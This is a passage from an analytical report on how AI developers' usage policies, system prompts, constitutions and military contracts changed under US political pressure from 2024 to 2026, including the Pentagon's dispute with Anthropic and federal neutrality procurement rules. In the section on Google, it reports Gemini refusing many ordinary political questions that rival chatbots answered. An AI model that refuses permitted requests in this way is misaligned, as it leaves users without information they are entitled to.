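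Anthropic tightened other parts of its *Usage Policy*, which now has a section against fake accounts, fake news outlets and hidden sponsorship. This section applies to commercial as well as political deception. The section on elections prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, an election authority or a news outlet. In its *2026 Usage Policy update*, Anthropic attributed the new section on deception to misuse it had seen by state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms. It said its policy had already prohibited these activities, but in scattered clauses.

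News coverage described the revision in opposite ways. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described Anthropic as tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms, while Rijo emphasized the end of the ban on targeting. Both descriptions are accurate, so a researcher who coded each revision only as "stricter" or "looser" would have to choose between them.

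Two further changes could matter for politics. Anthropic removed automated news content from its list of high-risk uses, so the policy no longer requires publishers to have a professional review election coverage that Claude wrote. Anthropic can also now restrict an account if it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 text required it to learn of one. This gives the company more discretion over political customers, and outsiders would struggle to see how it uses that discretion.

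Anthropic kept its ban on targeting through the 2026 midterms but never restored the general ban on campaign content it had in 2024. The 2024 ban now looks more like caution about a new technology than a rule tied to the election calendar, and that caution seems to have faded as Anthropic learned how people used the technology. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations sampled from a single week, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke the election rules. The analysis covered only Claude.ai, the consumer product, so it is weak evidence about campaign software firms that build on Anthropic's models.

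Anthropic times some of its measures to elections, and these would be the same whoever was ahead. In 2024 it introduced banners that direct people with questions about voting to reliable sources, and it offered European users a link to the European Parliament's election site. It brought the banners back for the 2026 midterms, with a link to the nonpartisan service TurboVote, and planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

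The midterms were only a month ago, so it is too soon to judge whether Anthropic will respond to the result. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, mainly covers how people used Claude and how its safeguards performed. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, compared with about half a percent in an October sample.

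### Claude's system prompts and constitution

How Claude discusses politics depends less on the usage policy than on its training, constitution and system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the prompts for the Claude website and apps, and their political passages have changed considerably since 2024.

In its July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3, Anthropic told the model to help express any view held by a significant number of people, even if the model disagreed with it, and then to discuss broader perspectives. Anthropic also told it to give objective information on controversial topics without "implying that there are reasonable perspectives on both sides". The prompt for the smaller Claude Haiku 3, dated the same day, doesn't mention politics.

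A later prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku put more emphasis on balance. If a user asked for a defense of a controversial position, the model was to make the best case for it, assess that case neutrally and then present a reasonable case for the other side. Anthropic specified that this applied to policies on both the left and the right. Judging by the other models listed in the prompt, Anthropic wrote it between October 2024 and February 2025, so it could predate or follow the election.

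In November 2025 Anthropic publicized its work on what it calls political even-handedness. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported that the company had rewritten the system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to encourage neutral terms. The model was also supposed to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own.

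The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 has a full section on even-handedness. Its main instructions are:

- **Arguments on request.** The model should make the best case that a position's defenders would make, and finish with opposing views or factual disputes. It may refuse only for very extreme positions, such as support for targeted political violence.
- **Its own opinions.** It should be cautious about sharing opinions on current political debates. It need not deny having any.
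- **Hostile questions.** It should treat a moral or political question as sincere even if the wording is inflammatory.
- **One-word answers.** It can decline to give a yes or no on a contested issue or public figure, and explain why.

The last instruction differs from OpenAI's approach in February 2025, when its example about misgendering required a one-word answer. Both companies were under pressure from the same administration, so pressure alone can't explain either choice.

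The case for political influence rests mainly on events in 2025. The July order made neutrality a condition of federal purchases, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interpreted Anthropic's neutrality work as an adjustment to current political demands in the US. It noted that training could reward answers that mention respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

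However, Anthropic had started this work earlier. It says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and Fortune corrected Roytburg's article for misstating when and why the training began. In July 2024, while Biden was president, Anthropic's prompt for Opus already included an instruction that would please many conservatives, to avoid "negative stereotyping of majority groups". The pressure probably led Anthropic to publicize and expand a policy it already had.

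The most revealing change is that the 2024 warning about implying that both sides are reasonable disappeared. By April 2026 the model was supposed to respond to a request for its political opinions with "a fair and accurate overview of existing positions". This could suit a government that accuses chatbots of dismissing conservative views, but it also suits anyone who found the earlier answers condescending. The balanced instructions for Claude 3.5 Haiku show that Anthropic was moving in this direction by February 2025, before the executive order.

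These instructions matter most when a user wants help choosing how to vote. Such requests made up about 0.01 percent of US conversations in the October sample. But in its December review, Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who knows nothing about either candidate for a judgeship has little other information to weigh against a slanted answer.

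Anthropic's public record of its prompts is unusually open but incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praised the company for publishing past prompts but found that it omits some instructions, including those for particular tools. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Willison noticed that a long passage against reproducing song lyrics appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. If a lawsuit can change a prompt that quickly, a complaint from the White House presumably could too.

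Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, states the same approach to politics in more general terms. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms and not volunteer its political opinions, much as a professional who deals with the public would. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults.

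Under the constitution, Claude must also refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, for example through election fraud or voter suppression, even if Anthropic makes the request. Unlike the defaults on political balance, this rule restricts whoever holds power, so a company writing its rules to please the government in office would have had little reason to include it.

### The commitments Anthropic removed

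In March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had deleted a set of voluntary commitments from its website. Anthropic had made them to the Biden administration in July 2023, along with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the removal and a reply from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company still intended to honor the commitments.

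The timing fits a change that depended on who won the election. The commitments carried Biden's name, and they disappeared about six weeks after his successor took office. Anthropic stood to gain from looking less attached to Biden's policies, even if it changed nothing else.

But these were promises about the company's conduct, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They weren't instructions to Claude or terms for customers, so removing them did not change Anthropic's written rules. The company also continued to report on its voluntary commitments. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) published a summary of its progress under several such frameworks, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* links its practices to international agreements, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. This is consistent with Clark's reply and suggests that Anthropic changed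 how it presented itself to a new government more than it changed what it did.

### Google's limits on election answers

In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict which questions about the 2024 elections its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, would answer. It described this as a precaution. By March 2024 Google was applying the limits in more countries with elections that year, including India. Users who asked about candidates or parties got a short refusal and a suggestion to try Google Search.

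Google's election rule began as a clear example of a calendar rule, meaning one timed to an election. Google announced it under Biden, nearly a year before the US vote, and it covered candidates of both parties. The announcement also came before the early 2024 scandal over Gemini's historical pictures, so the scandal can't have been the original reason for the rule, although it may have made Google more cautious.

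In March 2025, four months after the US election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still refused many political questions that rival chatbots answered. It sometimes struggled to identify the sitting president and vice president.

Google's slowness to relax its limits is evidence against a quick adjustment to the election's winner, since relaxing them would have been an easy way to please the new administration. Google was more likely slow because a wrong answer about a candidate can easily cause a scandal, while a refusal seldom does.

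It is unclear whether Google kept, eased or renewed the limits for the 2026 midterms. If it lifted them in 2025 and restored them before November 2026, they would be tied to the election calendar, but if it never lifted them, they have become an ordinary restriction on political content that happened to start in an election year.

### Meta's statements and its conservative adviser

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the training data on the internet. Its stated goal was to remove bias and have Llama explain both sides of a contentious issue.

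To support its claim of progress, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of prompts on debated topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3. The choice of Grok was notable because Musk was then working for the administration. In Anthropic's test later that year, Llama 4 had the lowest even-handedness score of the models compared.

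Meta's announcement came 75 days after the inauguration, and its language was closer to that of conservative critics than the language of OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules was. Those two companies promised balance without naming the side they had favored. Meta may have been more candid, since a model trained on text that leans left could well lean left too. But politics explains its choice to emphasize this in April 2025 more easily than a new discovery about training data does.

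In August 2025, as part of a legal settlement, Meta appointed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programs, as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Starbuck had sued in April after Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta therefore had a real fault to correct and an ordinary commercial reason to end the lawsuit.

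Neither reason required Meta to give its critic an advisory role. Meta could have corrected the falsehood and paid damages instead. The role gave a critic from the winning side continuing influence over how Meta defines bias. Meta seems unlikely to have agreed to the same terms under a Democratic president, although a progressive activist with an equally strong claim might have obtained something similar.

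The evidence on Meta does not include the rules themselves. The Llama 4 announcement states a goal and reports some results, and the settlement provides for an adviser, but neither reveals what Meta told its trainers or raters to do differently. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's policies line by line, but they have to infer any change in Meta's rules from what the company says about its models.

### Apple's leaked rater guidelines

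The strongest textual evidence that a rule change depended on who won the election comes from guidelines that Apple never meant to publish. Workers at TransPerfect, a contractor in Barcelona, used them to evaluate answers from Apple's AI. In September 2025, Politico compared a version from 2024 with one from March 2025.

The later version added diversity programs, vaccines and elections to the subjects that raters had to treat as sensitive, and removed passages on intolerance and systemic racism.

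Some of these edits are stronger evidence of political influence than others. A company might label elections as sensitive after any close vote, and vaccines were controversial long before 2024. Raters can also treat a topic as sensitive without preferring any opinion on it. The edits on diversity programs and systemic racism are more suggestive. The new administration began attacking diversity programs in its first days in office, and the edits brought the guidelines closer to its position by labeling such programs controversial and dropping references to systemic racism. This would fit a company anticipating the administration's wishes better than one responding to direct pressure, since the order on ideological neutrality was still four months away.

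Apple denied changing its policy. The contractor also rejected the political interpretation and said that the more than 70 guideline updates it had received within a year were routine.

At seventy updates a year, the timing is weaker evidence that Trump's victory led to the removal of the passage on systemic racism. If the older version dated from 1 July 2024 and the newer one from 1 March 2025, a steady rate would put about 47 updates between them, with roughly 24 before the election, 15 between the election and the inauguration, and 8 after Trump took office. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which update removed the passage, and Trump's victory couldn't have caused a removal in, say, August 2024.

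Frequent revision doesn't show that the edits were apolitical. A company that revises a document every five days can easily include a political change among corrections to formatting and examples. Calling the updates routine doesn't explain who asked for each one or why. Apple could settle much of the question by releasing the versions from October 2024 to March 2025 with their dates.

Two leaked versions are good evidence that the wording changed, if the documents are authentic and cover the same task. They can't show whether Apple or its contractor drafted a given edit, or whether teams in other cities received the same text. A contractor could also have moved a deleted passage into separate training materials. And because someone chose to leak these two versions, they may differ more than a typical pair.

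The effect on Apple's models is even less certain. After the new guidelines in March 2025 described diversity programs as sensitive, raters might have given lower grades to answers that praised them, which could have made later models more cautious. But if Apple used those grades only to check finished models, the guidelines could have changed its test scores without changing the answers iPhone users saw.

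## Rules on military and surveillance use

Government demands on AI companies are most explicit in military work. Outsiders don't know whether any official wanted Apple to change its rater guidelines, but the Pentagon told Anthropic which restrictions to drop and set a deadline. OpenAI's decision to loosen its military clauses in January 2024 is a useful comparison because no change of government could explain it.

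### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The Intercept (2024), which first noticed the edit, reported that the examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told customers not to harm themselves or others with its services and not to "develop or use weapons", but no longer mentioned the military or warfare.

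The edit mattered most for military work that doesn't involve weapons. An army that used ChatGPT to plan its fuel deliveries would have broken the old rule, at least on a literal reading, but probably not the new one.

OpenAI gave different explanations for the change. In the policy's changelog, OpenAI said it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A spokesperson said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, but wouldn't say whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general, The Decoder reported. In a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military"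 uses allowed this work.

The DARPA explanation is the most convincing because it identifies a problem that the old wording caused. If it is right, the change was a response to commercial demand, although the customer was a government. Readers of the changelog alone would have learned that the page was clearer, but not that a ban had been removed.

Biden was president at the time, and the election was almost ten months away. A company can therefore loosen its military rules without a change of government, which makes the timing of Google's later decision less suspicious.

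### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue. The weapons clause, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, covered technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another clause ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

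Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, 15 days after Trump's inauguration. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old text listed things that Google would not build, so a contract for a missile guidance system would have clearly breached it. Under the new text, Google could accept the contract and argue that it had supervised the work properly.

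Like the voluntary commitments Anthropic deleted a month later, these principles governed Google's own conduct, but they also limited which government contracts it could take.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" in a complicated geopolitical landscape and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). They said very little about what they had removed. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office complained that the closest they came to addressing the removal was a vague promise to "pursue AI responsibly".

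The case for political influence rests on the timing and on Google's efforts to win the new president's favor. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended the inauguration. Google could have anticipated what a Trump administration would want from its suppliers, or expected less criticism from Washington than under Biden.

There are good reasons to doubt that the election caused the change, however. Google announced it in a post about its 2024 report on responsible AI, so the date may reflect the company's publishing schedule. The post's appeal to "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" also doesn't sound meant to echo Trump. And Google had wanted military business for years. Markey's letter cites a *Wired* article from November 2021, when Biden was president, with a headline about Google cozying up to the Pentagon. OpenAI, a rival, had also dropped such a ban a year before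 Google did. Google would probably have loosened its principles under either president, though Trump's victory may have made early 2025 a comfortable time to do it.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years.

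The military used a version of the model called Claude Gov, which had its own usage policy. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

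The Pentagon accepted these two limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, and it signed the July agreement almost six months after Trump took office. In the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses".

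Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. This concession is stronger evidence of government influence than anything in the political rules of OpenAI, Meta or Apple, because neither side disputes that the government made a demand or that the company largely complied.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) His memo included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

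Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

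Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also gave a different kind of reason for each limit:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Today's models are too unreliable to control them. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to help with research on reliability.
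- **Mass surveillance.** It is incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

The first limit could disappear as the technology improves. The second limit rests mostly on principle, and it covered the uses where what was lawful differed most clearly from what was acceptable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Yet the department objected to a contract that ruled out both.

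As Amodei noted, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. If an agency bought such records for a whole city and asked Claude to profile every resident, a contract for all lawful uses would allow it if no other law prohibited it, while Anthropic's clause would forbid it. The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts should decide which uses to allow, and that no supplier should have a veto. Anthropic held that it could decline to sell its product for a purpose it considered dangerous, even a legal one.

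### The supply-chain designation

In a Truth Social post 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The formal designation came on 3 March, under two separate laws.

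The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Constantin reported that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

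However, Anthropic's technology was useful enough that the government did not cut all ties. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

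In a follow-up statement in March, Anthropic apologized for an internal post that had leaked to the press and said it had never sought a role in operational decisions, but it kept both limits.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in a California court and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the appeals court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the law it was reviewing.

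| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough |
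| Danger from Claude | No evidence that Anthropic could change or disable a deployed model | Built-in restrictions had already blocked government tasks |

The laws differ enough to explain part of the split. An American company that openly enforces its own terms is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is certainly a "person". Even so, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law didn't cover Anthropic either. Constantin reported that she argued Congress had been concerned with hostile states.

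The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which the difference in wording doesn't explain, since both were considering the same events. The California court relied heavily on a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

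The two courts also saw the practical risk differently. The majority in Washington was concerned about a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The California court found little support for a similar concern. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

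The Washington ruling matters more for the written rules of AI models in general, because the majority counted Claude's training on Anthropic's constitution among the restrictions that the company builds into the model. If other courts follow this reasoning, the Pentagon could treat a company's model spec as part of a national security risk, even if the company has no hostile intent. A developer that wants military contracts would then have a reason to write a less restrictive spec or train a separate model for the government.

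Critics and supporters of the designation disagree about how much control a supplier should keep. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argued that it leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon after the August decision. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

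Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth tried to do. The California court drew a similar distinction when it said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but not to impose such broad penalties. So even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's two limits.

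On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He noted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

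### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in the leaked post he later apologized for. He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival's contract on the day his own company lost its place with the Pentagon.

Hegseth's January memo is better evidence of what the other companies accepted. He required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI must have agreed to it in any contract they signed afterward, unless he made exceptions. He also told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. He said this while negotiating, but it fits the memo. OpenAI could have accepted the clause and still kept some technical safeguards, and these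 may have been the "safety layer". It is unclear whether Google or xAI negotiated any limits of their own.

More details of the companies' military contracts emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described a close relationship between the military and all four companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

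Even if OpenAI rejected it, the request shows that a customer may try to control a model's behavior by contract. Unlike an "any lawful use" clause, which covers what the customer may do, a limit on refusals governs how the model itself must behave, which is normally set out in a model spec. If a company agreed to such a limit, one of the most important rules for its model would be in a contract that the public might never see.

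The companies' public rules changed much less than their contracts in this period. OpenAI released no new version of its Model Spec between December 2025 and August 2026, so its February deal did not change that document. Anthropic's public usage policy stayed the same from September 2025 to November 2026, even as the company offered to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon. Google had removed the relevant pledge five months before its July 2025 award. When Hegseth issued his memo, neither OpenAI nor Google still had an explicit public ban on military work to repeal.

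Comparing public documents leaves a serious gap in the study of political pressure. A researcher with every version of Anthropic's public policy would find the 2026 changes on elections and fake news outlets, but nothing about what the company offered the military.

The contracts also depend heavily on trusting the customer to keep its promise to follow the usage policy. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov, so it might never have found out if an analyst had used the model for mass surveillance. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two limits or shutting down a deployed model, though Claude's training could still make it refuse some requests.

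The gap between public and military rules could grow. Constantin reported that in June 2026 Trump required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. A company that tightened its public rules would now need permission to retrain the military's model to match.

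## What the US government has asked of AI companies in writing

The Pentagon made its demands of Anthropic in contract talks, and outsiders learned the details only after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the US government have mostly published their requests. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked AI companies to deal with bias, but they meant different things by it. Biden's officials worried about models that disadvantage groups of people, such as a hiring tool that scores women lower than equally qualified men. Trump's officials worry about models that promote left-wing ideas, and they count some efforts to prevent such disadvantages as examples.

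Some of these documents bind federal agencies, some bind companies that want to sell to those agencies, and others are not binding. Almost none orders an AI company to change its rules.

### The Biden administration's requests

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments, most of them about security and testing. Two of the commitments mentioned bias. The companies promised to publish reports on their models that covered "effects on fairness and bias", but could decide how often to report and in how much detail, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). They also promised to prioritize research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" and to release AI that mitigates those dangers, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

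Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments in September. The July text had described the "insidiousness and prevalence" of the dangers. Within two months, under the same president, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) softened this to their "potential magnitude and prevalence".

The commitments didn't specify how a chatbot should answer a political question. A company could have kept its promise to mitigate bias by checking whether its model gave worse medical advice to Black patients, without changing its guidance on taxes or immigration. It could also have told raters to reward answers that mention discrimination, since the commitments didn't prescribe a method.

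In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI policy to be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights" and directed agencies to guard against discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but this requirement did not concern how models answer political questions.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He could not revoke the voluntary commitments in the same way, because the companies had made them. Anthropic took them off its website about six weeks later but said it would still honor them.

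### Executive Order 14319

In January 2025, days after taking office, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order placed no duty on companies, but they could learn from it what the new administration disliked. OpenAI released its rewritten Model Spec about three weeks later, and that timing makes it a little more likely that OpenAI was responding to the administration when it chose the examples.

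Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025 under the title "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", turned this view into a condition of federal purchases. The order has two principles, which Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, repeated in his instructions to agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gives them as follows:

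- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis. It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

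The neutrality principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. It prohibits only intentional judgments, so a developer whose model leans left because of its training data hasn't broken it. The principle also has an exception for judgments users can see, which may cover a developer that openly sells a progressive or conservative model.

The principles would be hard for either party to oppose, but the order's examples favor the right. Trump listed concepts he considered objectionable in a model, including "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and gave no comparable list of right-wing ideas. Under the truth-seeking principle, a chatbot asked by a federal employee whether unconscious bias affects hiring should describe the research and its disputes. But a vendor who has read the list might prefer a model that says as little as possible.

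The order criticizes a model that wouldn't approve of misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI had already put nearly the same scenario in its Model Spec in February 2025, so it cannot have taken the example from the order. Both probably got it from the public mockery of Google's Gemini in early 2024. Critics of chatbots may therefore have influenced the government and the companies separately, which would make their texts similar even if neither had copied the other.

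The two administrations' requests can conflict directly. If a user asks an image generator for a picture of a surgeon, a developer worried about bias against groups might want the generator to show women and Black surgeons more often than its training data would lead it to. Trump's order gives manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an example of the problem it addresses. A balanced answer to a question about tax rates, however, would satisfy both administrations.

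### The budget office's contract terms

An executive order of this kind has little effect until agencies know what to write in their contracts. Vought's memo, numbered M-26-04 and dated 11 December 2025, gave them a timetable:

- **From 11 December 2025,** every new request for bids on a large language model must include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they extend one.
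- **By 11 March 2026,** agencies must update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.
- **On 11 December 2027,** the memo expires unless the budget director decides otherwise.

The rules cover models built into other software and apply regardless of how an agency plans to use the model. Vought exempted national security systems, although he encouraged agencies to follow the memo there too. Agencies that download a free open-source model only have to check it against the principles.

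Every vendor has to supply four things: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data (usually called model, system or data cards), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. OpenAI and Anthropic already published material of this kind, and a general email inbox satisfies the last requirement. A large developer can therefore meet the minimum mostly by submitting documents it already has.

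An agency can ask for considerably more if it thinks a particular use requires it, for example when a chatbot will talk to the public:

- **Instructions and filters.** The agency may ask for the system prompt, especially instructions for questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation, and for the kinds of output that the developer's filters block.
- **Bias tests.** It may ask for results and methods. Vought's example is a set of paired prompts on political topics, such as requests to defend a Republican tax plan and a Democratic one, whose answers a tester can compare.
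- **Foreign and state influence.** It may ask what training took place outside the US, and what the developer changed to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one.
- **Controls and later changes.** It may ask for tools that let it add its own instructions, and for details of anything a reseller did to the model.

The third item lets a federal agency find out what a company changed for Colorado or the European Union, but Vought included no matching question about changes made to please the federal government. Someone studying political pressure would want to know about both kinds of change.

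Vought told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also recognized that many agencies buy through resellers, who can supply only what the developer is willing to share.

Agencies should label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the original order, the vendor may also have to pay for removing its model. The label also adds a risk of liability under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes false statements material to a federal payment can owe triple damages.

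None of this requires a developer to change the model it sells to everyone else. An agency could use its own system prompt to make a government chatbot more cautious about politics while the public version stayed the same. Developers might still prefer to train one model that satisfies every customer, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had neutrality rules they could show a federal buyer. The memo gives both companies a reason to keep those rules even if their users lose interest in them.

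The memo could lapse before Trump leaves office in January 2029, so its end would not necessarily reflect a change of government. If a company relaxed its neutrality rules in early 2028, the end of the contract condition would be a plausible cause, even though the president had not changed.

### How the Energy Department applied the memo

The Department of Energy told its contracting officers how to carry out the memo on 8 May 2026, about two months after the March deadline. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a ready-made contract clause, which shows how a general principle can become stricter when an agency puts it into practice.

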